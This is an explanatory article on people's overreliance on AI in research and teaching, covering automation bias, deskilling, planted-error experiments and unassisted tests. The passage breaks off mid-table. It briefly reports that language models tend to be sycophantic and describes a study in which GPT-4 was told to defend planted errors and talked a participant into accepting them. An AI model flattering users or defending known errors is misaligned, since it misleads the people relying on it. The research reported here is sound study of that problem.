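# Overreliance on AI in research and teaching: how people lose the ability to check the work, and what helps them keep it

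## What overreliance is and what checking AI work requires

Overreliance on AI means accepting wrong AI output that the user could have caught by checking. Psychologists and engineers saw the same problem with automation in cockpits and chemical plants long before chatbots existed. It now arises in universities too, where students and researchers use large language models (systems such as ChatGPT that generate text and code on request) to summarise papers, analyse data and draft arguments. Errors that nobody catches end up in theses and articles. Over time, people who often hand over a task may also lose the ability to tell good work from bad, and beginners may never gain it.

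Suppose a doctoral student is evaluating a reading programme that 20 of 40 schools adopted, using test scores for 1,900 pupils. She asks a language model for the analysis and gets working code, a table and two paragraphs reporting a significant effect. The code treats the 1,900 pupils as independent observations. But whole schools adopted the programme, and pupils in the same school tend to resemble one another, so the data contain less information than 1,900 independent observations would, and the effect may be noise. Her supervisor asks why the test is valid for these data, and she cannot say. The methods textbook on her shelf explains the problem, and a model that allows for differences between schools would have taken her an afternoon.

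She accepted a wrong analysis, which is overreliance. She also could not have defended the analysis if it had been right, a problem that the usual definitions of overreliance cover less clearly.

### Accepting and rejecting

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI output is wrong** | Overreliance, if a check within reach would have caught the error | Appropriate reliance |

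*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines overreliance more broadly, as accepting any incorrect advice. The narrower definition is more useful to a supervisor because, if the student had no way to detect the error, telling her to be careful would not help. She would need better tools or a statistician.

The table doesn't fully capture appropriate reliance, which in the same paper means telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. A user who accepts every answer from a system that is right 95 per cent of the time will land in a good cell of the table 95 per cent of the time without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The follow rate, the share of AI answers a user adopts, should therefore be measured separately for right and wrong answers. The override rate is the share of wrong answers that the user rejects. An examiner can estimate it with planted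 errors, which are known mistakes put into AI output to see whether the user catches them.

Some schemes also consider what the user thought beforehand. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines overreliance as switching away from a correct initial answer after seeing wrong advice. This definition suits a laboratory task with a first and a second answer, but it doesn't cover the doctoral student, who never had a first answer. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) classifies the AI's advice as better than, similar to or worse than what the person would have reached alone. That is easier to apply to a literature summary that is neither right nor wrong.

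All these definitions are about behavior. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish overreliance from trust, which is an attitude. Someone can distrust a tool and still use its answer because their work is due that night.

Rejecting a correct AI answer and accepting a wrong one seldom do equal harm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) deals with community health workers in India. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and her supervisors, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. The difference depends on how good the fallback is. If a doctor rejects an accurate AI diagnosis and has no good alternative, the patient may die.

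### Following bad advice and missing what the machine missed

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. Early research on it focused on aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center on several years of work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, distinguishes two errors. People commit an error of commission when they follow an automated directive without verifying it, or despite contrary information in front of them. They commit an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid did not detect it.

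In one of Skitka's experiments, people missed events that an automated aid failed to announce and followed its wrong directives. Eighty undergraduates performed simulated flight tasks on a computer, and half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka's team told these participants that the aid could fail but the gauges never did. On six of the 100 events the aid stayed silent, and the aided group missed an average of 2.44 of them, against 0.18 in the group without an aid. On six others the aid gave a wrong directive, and participants followed an average of 3.92 of them. They estimated that the aid was about 81 per cent reliable, when the true figure was 94, so knowing that it made mistakes evidently did not make them look at the gauges. Yet over all 100 events the aided group did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, so the answer cannot simply be to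 remove the aid.

The student's choice of test was an error of commission. Suppose her data file also lists 140 pupils twice and the model does not mention it. If she does not check for duplicates, she makes an error of omission, which is harder to avoid because the output contains no claim for her to doubt.

### Offloading, surrender and skill

If the student had worked out for herself that pupils cluster within schools, chosen a suitable model and asked the AI only to write the code, she would have been offloading. Cognitive offloading means handing a defined task to a tool while keeping control of the reasoning around it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, contrast it with what they call cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, as if it were their own. They tested this idea in three experiments with reasoning puzzles.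 Deliberation continues in offloading but not in surrender. The finished page can look identical in both cases, and a supervisor usually finds out which it was by asking the student for her reasons.

Overreliance requires the answer to be wrong, but surrender describes only how someone reached it, so surrender to a correct answer counts as appropriate reliance in the table. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender may even be sensible, since deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best available policy. That is a fair defence for someone who only needs the answer, but not for an author or an examiner, who has to give grounds for it.

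Either habit may affect ability if repeated over months. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, a failure in a single instance, from overdependence, a pattern of substituting the system for one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other, and both can lead to deskilling. Detecting deskilling requires an unassisted test, which measures the same skill without AI after a period of AI use.

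For beginners, the risk is never acquiring a skill rather than losing one. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, describe a trainee surgeon who receives the classification of a fracture and a recommended fixation before forming any view. The trainee may become good at verifying answers and never learn to produce one. They argue that an experienced surgeon tests the recommendation against a framework built over years, while the trainee may take the recommendation as the framework. If so, it is doubtful that the trainee can even verify answers, because they have little to check them against. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) raises the same worry about companies, where junior staff lose the work that would have developed their judgement.

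### What a checker needs

To check AI work, a person needs the skill to recognise an error, evidence that does not come from the AI, and the time and motive to look. If any one of these is missing, an error can get through. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) distinguish three cases: a reviewer whose competence has decayed, a reviewer who defers to the tool, and an expert who has not followed the current situation. Retraining in statistics would help the first but might do nothing for the other two.

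Skill depends on practice, which AI removes. Gan and Gan model an organisation's future skill as the present skill that survives plus whatever new practice and training have taken effect. They show why a well-run organisation might let that total fall. Let m be the probability of missing an error while an automated checker works, K the human skill available and G the precision of the checker. Their central condition is ∂²m/∂K∂G > 0, which means that more skill still reduces misses, but by less as the checker improves. An organisation that weighs costs will therefore provide less practice. In their numerical illustration, the best checker raises detection from 86.8 to 99.3 per cent while it works. The organisation then keeps no routine practice and catches only 21.5 per cent of errors when the checker first fails, against 75.0 per cent with the weakest checker. These figures come from a model,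 not from observation. The condition can also fail, since some tools make expert interpretation more valuable. The decision makers in the model foresee the loss of skill, so the argument does not depend on laziness or complacency.

People can lose independent evidence without deciding to. The student might ask the same language model to review its own code, then to explain why the test is valid, then to find supporting literature. She would then have four documents that all came from one source. *Innovating with Generative AI* describes a corporate version, the "automation trap", in which teams refine products against simulated customers and screen them with AI-trained criteria, and the process drifts from the market it was meant to track. In research, the remedy is usually dull work, because someone has to open the raw data or the cited article.

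Most people use AI to save time, and a thorough check can use up the time saved. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people may default to the model's output when a task demands more attention than they have, and that institutions that treat AI as authoritative and smooth interfaces both give the impression that checking is unnecessary. A long run of correct answers further weakens the motive to check. Two kinds of safeguard are meant to restore it. A cognitive forcing function is an interface step that makes the user think about the task before going on. A documented review is a written record of who checked which claim, how they checked it, and what they found.

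### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained how automation undermines the people who are supposed to back it up. She was a psychologist at University College London and wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits.

Her argument starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates everything a machine can do. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over if it fails. Takeovers usually happen when something has gone wrong, so they require more skill than ordinary running, but the operator no longer gets the practice that ordinary running provided. An operator who has only been monitoring loses the fine timing of manual control and may set the process swinging around its target. Knowledge fades too, because recall depends on frequent use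 and because people learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant, which manual operators used to get by coming in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process.

Monitoring is no easier, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The same warning applies to documented review. More fundamentally, Bainbridge called monitoring an "impossible task" when the designer installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, since the operator then has no good basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept.

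She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Many of today's supervisors are like those former operators. They learned to spot clustered data by running routine analyses themselves, and their students may not run any. She suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator.

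### How language models differ from control rooms

*Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) extends the argument to programming assistants and similar tools, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends it to AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. The argument does not fully apply to these tools, partly because someone checking a thesis chapter can usually stop to think, which a pilot in flight cannot do. Bainbridge observed that people who are not under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers.

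The other differences mostly make checking harder. Skitka's participants could check the aid against accurate gauges on the same screen. A chat window has no equivalent, and the explanation and citations typically come from the same model that produced the claim. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but language models present invented content in the same fluent, confident prose as everything else, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, and cannot reliably signal uncertainty. A hallucinated reference, which cites a work that does not exist, still lists plausible authors and a year. Models also tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right. If the student had asked whether it was fine to treat the pupils as independent, the model might well have said yes.

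The range of skills people hand over also matters. Few people regret that calculators have slowed mental arithmetic. Ibrahim and colleagues say this is because the tool is highly reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. They argue that language models met none of these conditions across the fields in which people used them. Better models will weaken the complaint about reliability, but they won't make the skills any narrower. A student who lets a model do her reading, reasoning and writing gives up practice in the abilities she would need to check its work.

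## Measuring how far people defer to AI answers

To measure deference, researchers have to know which of the AI's answers were wrong, and in ordinary work nobody knows this at the time. In experiments, they therefore decide beforehand which answers will be right and which will be wrong, then count how often people accept each kind.

### Planting errors

The experimenter chooses tasks with known answers and prepares a correct AI answer and a plausible wrong one for each. The experimenter then randomly selects which of the two a participant gets. The participant may consult the AI or ignore it, and gives their own final answer. A comparison group does the same tasks without AI.

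Some people who agree with a wrong AI answer would have made the same mistake unaided, so their agreement doesn't show that the AI influenced them. Researchers need the comparison group to estimate how many such people there are. They need separate follow rates for right and wrong answers just as much. Suppose an AI is right 80 per cent of the time and a user adopts 85 per cent of its answers. She might be adopting 95 per cent of the right answers and 45 per cent of the wrong ones, which would mean she catches more than half of the errors. Or she might be adopting 85 per cent of both, in which case she could be rejecting answers at random.

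A supervisor can run a small version of this. He might give the doctoral student 20 short AI-written analyses, six of them with errors that her methods textbook would let her catch, and ask her to accept or correct each one. She should have her usual books and software and enough time to check the analyses. Six errors are too few to measure her override rate precisely. If the true rate were 50 per cent, catching anywhere from one to five of them would be unsurprising. The test can still identify someone who catches nearly all or nearly none of the errors. Afterwards, the supervisor has to tell her which errors he planted so that none of them ends up in her thesis.

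### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave planted errors in an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right one that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to find the price of the ball. The answer is five cents, though ten comes to mind first.

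In Study 1, 359 people attempted seven puzzles in a university laboratory. 121 people worked alone, and 238 had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden prompts made the model give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, always with a short rationale. Participants could choose how much to use the chat.

They opened it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of the right answers and 79.8 per cent of the wrong ones, so they had some, but limited, ability to tell the two apart.

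People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. With the chat available, accuracy rose 25 percentage points to 71.0 per cent when the experimenters had set the AI to be right. It fell about 14 points (15 in the paper's summary) to 31.5 per cent when they had set the AI to be wrong. Both chat results include puzzles on which the participant never opened the chat, so the effect on people who read the AI's answer must have been larger.

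People with AI were also more confident, averaging 77.0 on a 100-point scale, compared with 65.3 for people working alone. Their accuracy was only about five points higher overall, because roughly half of the AI's answers were wrong. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers from the AI were not significantly less confident than the others.

People whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer, while those who scored one standard deviation higher on fluid intelligence, measured by a two-minute reasoning test, had odds about three-quarters lower. People who enjoy effortful thinking opened the chat less often and did better when the AI was set to give wrong answers. But once they had opened it, there was no reliable evidence that they followed it less than others did.

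Study 2 added time pressure. It had 485 participants, most of them online and the rest in the laboratory. All of them could use the AI on every puzzle except one, which served as the baseline. About half had 30 seconds per puzzle, and any puzzle they didn't answer in time counted as wrong. Shaw and Nave separated the 315 people who opened the chat at least twice from the 170 who opened it once or never.

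| Percentage correct | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline puzzle without AI | 46.9 | 32.6 |
| People who used the AI once or never | 51.5 | 34.0 |
| People who used it at least twice, AI set to be right | 80.0 | 71.3 |
| People who used it at least twice, AI set to be wrong | 20.4 | 12.1 |

People did not rely on the AI more when they had a time limit. They opened the chat on 49.9 per cent of puzzles with the limit and 53.9 per cent without it, and followed wrong answers about as often (72.3 against 74.6 per cent). The limit lowered accuracy for everybody, but people with a time limit and a correct AI still did far better than people with no limit and no AI. That benefit probably explains a good deal of everyday use.

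The users in the table chose how much to consult the AI, so the rows do not compare randomly assigned groups. But the two groups scored nearly the same on the intelligence test, so ability is unlikely to explain the difference. Participants were even worse than in Study 1 at telling right AI answers from wrong ones. Without a time limit, they followed 80.3 per cent of right answers and 74.6 per cent of wrong ones, and trust was the only trait that predicted whether they followed the AI. In a third experiment, money and immediate feedback raised the override rate but did not eliminate overreliance.

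### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A researcher who lacks evidence should often decline to answer, but Shaw and Nave did not measure this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants could always decline to answer. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

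In the first experiment, participants without AI declined 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for those who could consult it. The live model had not responded to about a tenth of requests, so the team repeated the experiment with wrong answers saved from the first run. This time the rates were 44 per cent without AI and 3 per cent with it.

In the next three experiments, some participants earned ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The team had predicted that these payments would make people decline more often and that the AI would weaken this effect, but the second prediction failed in all three experiments. When reminders of the payment rule appeared beside every question, payment raised the rate of declining from 32 to 41 per cent without AI and from 2 to 8 per cent with it, a similar rise in percentage points.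 Payment also made people consult the AI less, from 5.3 times in six questions to 4.5.

In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, much as summaries now appear above search results. Without payment, participants declined to answer 35 per cent of questions when they had no AI and 1 per cent when they saw its answers. So the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to ask the AI.

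Participants with AI answered more questions and got fewer right. Across the unpaid conditions of the last three experiments, accuracy was 27.5 per cent without AI and 9.2 per cent with it, so the AI must have stopped people from answering some questions correctly. Average confidence, which the team measured in only one experiment, was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain the result, because the advice was usually wrong. That argument seems too quick, because participants did not know the advice was usually wrong and could not have learned it from six questions without feedback. Under the payment rule, a participant who thinks her probability of being right is p expects to earn 0.10p − 0.10(1 − p) dollars by answering, which is positive whenever p exceeds one half. Paid participants with AI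 reported an average confidence of 73.5. Given that confidence, answering was the right decision, and their mistake was overestimating how likely they were to be right.

Someone who overestimates the AI on film trivia needs to learn where it fails, and urging her to be humble may not help much. The team did not record whether participants looked anything up elsewhere, and nobody has yet run the same test with an AI that is usually correct. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, got several of the questions right, but every model the team tried failed on the hardest.

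### Experienced professionals

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who, unlike undergraduates and online volunteers answering trivia, have expertise and a lot to lose. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale that guides what happens to the patient next. What appeared to be an AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were all correct for the first ten, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

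Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct category 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggested category was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones. The very experienced group had only five people, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to overstate a finding when the suggested category was too high.

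These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so the gap combines the help from a correct suggestion with the harm from a wrong one. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* separates the two effects by having nine readers judge the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called 63.3 per cent unremarkable without AI and 23.3 per cent with it. The share fell from 60.0 to 46.7 per cent among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3 per cent among very experienced ones. The study is small, with 30 readings behind each percentage, but it agrees with the mammography result that experience protects readers, at least against false alarms.

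AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI had missed the cancer. They also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. Skitka found the same kind of omission error with her flight simulator. The radiologists' eye movements suggest that the error arises because readers search less where the AI has flagged nothing.

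An examiner also has to decide which response to measure. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists categorised breast images and recommended what to do next. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong but the trainee had chosen the right category, the trainee still changed the recommendation to match the AI in 19.4 per cent of cases. A test that scored only the categories would have missed this. Similarly, a research student might read a regression table correctly but then copy a conclusion from the AI that the table does not support.

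### Misjudging one's own work

People often decide whether to check something by how sure they feel, so it matters whether their confidence matches their accuracy when they use AI. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues gave 246 Americans 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. As Dolan (2025) reports in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, participants thought they had solved about 17 problems but had actually solved about 13. That was still about three more than an earlier group solved without AI.

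A second experiment, with 452 people, added a proper control group and a bonus for estimating one's own score correctly. The bonus did not eliminate the overestimation. Without AI, the weakest performers overestimated themselves most, which is the usual pattern, but with AI, strong and weak performers overestimated themselves by similar amounts. Participants also felt about as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately.

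*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. When a novice writes an essay alone, it reads like a novice's work, and she can judge from it roughly how skilled she is. With AI she can produce a page that looks expert, so she can no longer judge her skill by what she produces. The same would apply to the doctoral student, whose clustered data came back as a tidy table with a significant effect.

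Fernandes and colleagues required everyone to use the AI, and people who choose when to consult it may judge their own performance more accurately. Shaw and Nave's third experiment gives some support for this, since the answers people were more confident in were somewhat more likely to be right. Neither result justifies measuring confidence instead of testing people with planted errors.

### Signs of deference in ordinary use

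Planted errors show the result of deference, but an editor or teacher may want to detect it as it happens. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of it in the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 participants. The participants ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The team planted 11 errors in the article summary and 20 in the travel advice, along with a false ranking of the survival items. They instructed the model, GPT-4, to defend its errors if questioned.

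The team cut each recording into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used a computer to group similar stretches, and looked for groups whose members had kept especially many or few of the planted errors. They found five patterns.

Heavy copying was the clearest sign of overreliance. In the travel task, people who kept many errors copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and rarely edited what they had pasted. People who kept few errors pasted one to three times and revised the text. Careful users also tended to read the task before turning to the AI, a pattern that never appeared among those who relied on it heavily. In the ranking task, heavy reliers went back to the AI for each item, while careful users read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves. When summarising the article, careful users made small changes at precise places, while heavy reliers scrolled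 quickly to a prominent spot and moved large blocks of text.

In the remaining pattern, nine participants in the ranking task relied heavily on the AI even though they had noticed something odd, paused for a long time, and written and rewritten a question to it. One said he had discussed his disagreement with the model and that "it convinced me". These participants were questioning the same AI that had made the error, and it had been instructed not to back down.

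None of these signs proves overreliance in an individual. Someone who pastes a lot may be short of time or may have checked the text elsewhere. Liu and colleagues set a 15-minute limit that made AI help necessary, and they say they have too little data to build a predictive model. A teacher who sees a paragraph arrive in one paste has reason to ask the student about it, but not to penalize them.

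In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations, each consisting of an AI reply and the user's next message. In 368,644 of these exchanges, the AI made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user engaged with it. A language model classified the users' messages. Users asked for support ("Are you sure?") or disputed the answer in 28.7 per cent of cases, and carried on in the rest.

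This scrutiny varied widely between conversations. Among those with at least five such exchanges, the top tenth had scrutiny rates above 70 per cent. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing. Technical work may invite more scrutiny because code that fails gives the user an error message, though the transcripts are not enough to confirm this. The AI often gave users little to check. It appealed to research, experts or some other authority in about 32 per cent of replies and included a web address in 1.3 per cent.

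The 28.7 per cent figure should not be treated as an override rate. Biswas and Lin did not determine which answers were right, and some of the challenges were mistaken. They could not see whether a user opened a book or another browser tab to check an answer. They also left out replies to which the user never responded, so the figure misses cases where someone copied the final answer and closed the window, which a measure of deference should include. Transcripts can show where people question AI, but measuring how often they follow right and wrong answers requires knowing which answers contain errors.

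### When a person adds accuracy

Given those follow rates, one can work out whether a person improves on the AI or makes its results worse. Let a be the AI's accuracy, f the follow rate on right answers and g the follow rate on wrong ones. Let s be the chance that a user who rejects a wrong answer then finds the correct one. If each question has a single right answer, a user who replaces a right AI answer will be wrong, and the joint accuracy of user and AI is

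a·f + (1 − a)(1 − g)·s.

Suppose an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and a user follows its right answers 93 per cent of the time (f = 0.93) and its wrong answers 80 per cent of the time (g = 0.8), about as often as participants did in Shaw and Nave's Study 1. Suppose also that she finds the correct answer half of the time after rejecting a wrong one (s = 0.5). Joint accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.847, which is lower than the 0.9 the AI achieves alone.

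Out of 1,000 questions, the AI answers 900 correctly, but she turns 63 of those into wrong answers by rejecting the AI's answer. Of the 100 it gets wrong, she rejects 20 and corrects 10 of them. She ends up with 53 fewer correct answers than the AI alone. Even if she corrected all 20, her accuracy would be 0.857, compared with the AI's 0.900.

The person adds accuracy when the repairs outnumber the spoiled answers:

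(1 − a)(1 − g)·s > a(1 − f).

Dividing both sides by (1 − a)(1 − f) gives

(1 − g)·s / (1 − f) > a / (1 − a).

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is correct, which are 9 to 1 in the example. The left-hand side is 0.1/0.07, or about 1.4. This user would therefore improve on an AI that was right less than about 59 per cent of the time, but she would make the answers of a more accurate one worse. To improve on an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, while catching and repairing errors at the same rate, she would have to accept almost 99 per cent of its right answers. If the AI were right 99 per cent of the time, the odds would be 99 to 1. So as models improve, reviewers need to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones just to avoid lowering accuracy.

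The mammography figures fit the formula directly, because f is a radiologist's accuracy when the suggestion is right and (1 − g)·s is her accuracy when it is wrong. With 70 per cent of suggestions right, as in the main set of 40 images, inexperienced readers would be correct about 62 per cent of the time and moderately experienced readers about 64 per cent. Both groups would do better by copying every suggestion, which would make them correct 70 per cent of the time. Very experienced readers would be correct 71 per cent of the time, slightly better than if they copied.

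People working with an AI can also do worse than the AI alone in studies that don't plant errors in its answers. Fernandes and colleagues found that ChatGPT alone scored higher on the law school problems than people did with its help. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, discusses a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic cases, doctors without it scored 74, and the model alone scored 92. The trial graded the quality of reasoning on written cases, so the formula applies only loosely. But the doctors evidently didn't use much of the model's good advice, which is underreliance.

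### Is it unreasonable to follow the AI?

The formula also supports an objection to this line of research. A user who adopts every answer has f = g = 1 and a joint accuracy of a, which is 0.90 in the example. That is higher than the accuracy of the seemingly careful user who rejected a few answers, yet Shaw and Nave would count some of this behaviour as surrender. If the first user's accuracy without AI would be about 46 per cent, as it was for their participants, following the AI is a good policy when all that matters is the number of correct answers.

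Telling her to be more sceptical in general could make things worse. If she rejected one answer in five at random, joint accuracy would fall to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.73. A larger gap between f and g would help, but she can only get that by learning something about the particular answer she is judging.

How much evidence she needs before replacing the AI's answer depends on what she would replace it with. Let q be the probability that the AI's answer is wrong. If she keeps it, she is right with probability 1 − q, and if she replaces it, she is right with probability q·s. Replacing it is the better choice when q·s > 1 − q, which means q > 1/(1 + s). With s = 0.5, she should be at least two-thirds sure that the AI is wrong. She started with a one in ten chance that it was wrong, so she needs evidence 18 times as likely to appear if the answer is wrong as if it is right. Opening the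 data file and finding that the pupils are spread across 40 schools may well be strong enough evidence, but a vague feeling of unease is not.

Her third option is to look the matter up before deciding. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much effort the check takes and how much harm an error would do.

The objection therefore works against anyone who treats a high follow rate as a fault in itself, but it is weaker as a defence of the student. To follow an adviser because it is usually right, she needs some idea of how often it is right on questions like hers, and people can misjudge that badly, as Marcoccia's participants did. Accuracy of 90 per cent on routine analyses may be a poor guide to accuracy on clustered data. Joint accuracy also does not measure whether she can justify the conclusion to her examiners.

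### From planted errors to ordinary work

A second objection is that the experiments exaggerate how far people defer to AI. Reasoning puzzles are designed to tempt people into one particular mistake, and Shaw and Nave's AI made the same mistake. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some of the participants counted as following the faulty AI would have reached its answer anyway. This is a fair criticism of using the 79.8 per cent figure to measure the AI's influence, but it does not explain the drop in accuracy, because the group without AI faced the same temptation.

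Errors were also much more frequent than most users of a current model would see. About half of the AI's answers were wrong in Shaw and Nave's experiments, 30 per cent in the main mammogram set and nearly all in the film questions. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. People who notice frequent errors should become warier, so they would follow wrong answers more often in ordinary work, where a long run of good answers makes them less careful. But participants who get no feedback may never notice the errors. The mix of cases can affect professionals too. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the concern that a reading list with unusually many cancers may shift a radiologist's threshold for flagging an image without the radiologist realising it.

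Making planted errors as rare as real ones would answer the objection, but the study would no longer fit in a laboratory session. If 2 per cent of answers are wrong, a participant has to work through 2,500 of them to encounter 50 errors. An organisation that reviews thousands of AI outputs a month could add a few known errors and build up an estimate over a year, provided it removes them before anyone acts on them.

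Trials in ordinary practice give a more favourable picture of people working with AI. Sánchez describes a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 women, in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading by two radiologists. The AI also cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which include those that screening missed, were no more common with AI. So radiologists can be very prone to automation bias in an experiment and still do better with a good AI in the clinic. These totals do not show how often a radiologist caught the AI's mistakes, and a hospital would need that figure to know what would happen if the AI got worse.

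## Testing whether people can still do the task after AI is taken away

Follow rates describe what people do while they have an AI. Good work done with AI is poor evidence of what people can do without it, so researchers have to take it away and test them. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave one group of Turkish high school students a GPT-4 tutor for their mathematics exercises. These students scored about 65 per cent on the exercises, while students with only their books and notes scored 28 per cent. Both groups then scored about 32 per cent on an exam taken without AI.

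A score earned with AI measures what the person and the AI achieve together. If the language model had happened to choose the right analysis for the doctoral student's schools, her table would have looked just as good whether or not she understood clustered data. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites an experiment in which Wiles and colleagues gave non-technical consultants AI for data science tasks. The consultants lost their extra ability when the AI was taken away, and Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton.

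### How the test works

The experimenter randomly assigns people to practise a task with or without AI, then tests everyone without AI on the same problems, which are similar to the ones they practised. The difference between the groups' average scores is the effect of practising with AI rather than without it.

She can't simply compare students who use AI with students who don't. Shen and Tamkin mention a programming course in which weaker students were more likely to ask AI for help. In a course like that, AI users would do worse in the exam even if AI hadn't harmed them.

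The control group also has to do without AI, which is hard to arrange online. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the control group used AI anyway, and about 25 per cent still did after stricter warnings. The team moved to another recruitment platform, where it could check screen recordings. In the Turkish school, a teacher and another member of staff watched each classroom. If control participants secretly use AI during practice, they also miss the practice, so the gap between the groups shrinks. If people use AI in the final test, their scores don't show what they can do without it.

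The gap between the groups' average scores is often small compared with the ordinary differences between people, so the experimenter needs a lot of participants. Researchers usually express the gap as Cohen's d, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the scores. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of size d at the usual significance level, each group needs roughly 16/d² people, or about 400 for a d of 0.2 and 25 for a d of 0.8. A supervisor who gives his one student an unassisted test will learn whether she can do the analysis today, which may be all he needs to know, but he won't learn whether AI is the reason for the result.

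A gap between the groups can appear when both improve but one improves less, so it doesn't show that anyone lost an ability. In a short experiment with learners, unequal improvement is the more likely explanation. To detect deskilling, researchers have to follow people who already had the skill through months of AI use.

### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three of these experiments, with 1,222 Americans recruited online. Grace Liu of Carnegie Mellon University, who led this work, is not the Liu who led the study of copying and scrolling. According to Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes*, the paper has since passed peer review, and the team presented it at the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026.

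In the first experiment, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. For the first 12, the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could get the answer just by typing "answer?". They took the sidebar away for the last three problems, which everyone worked on alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on getting answers right, so Liu's team treated skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

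| Unassisted test | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
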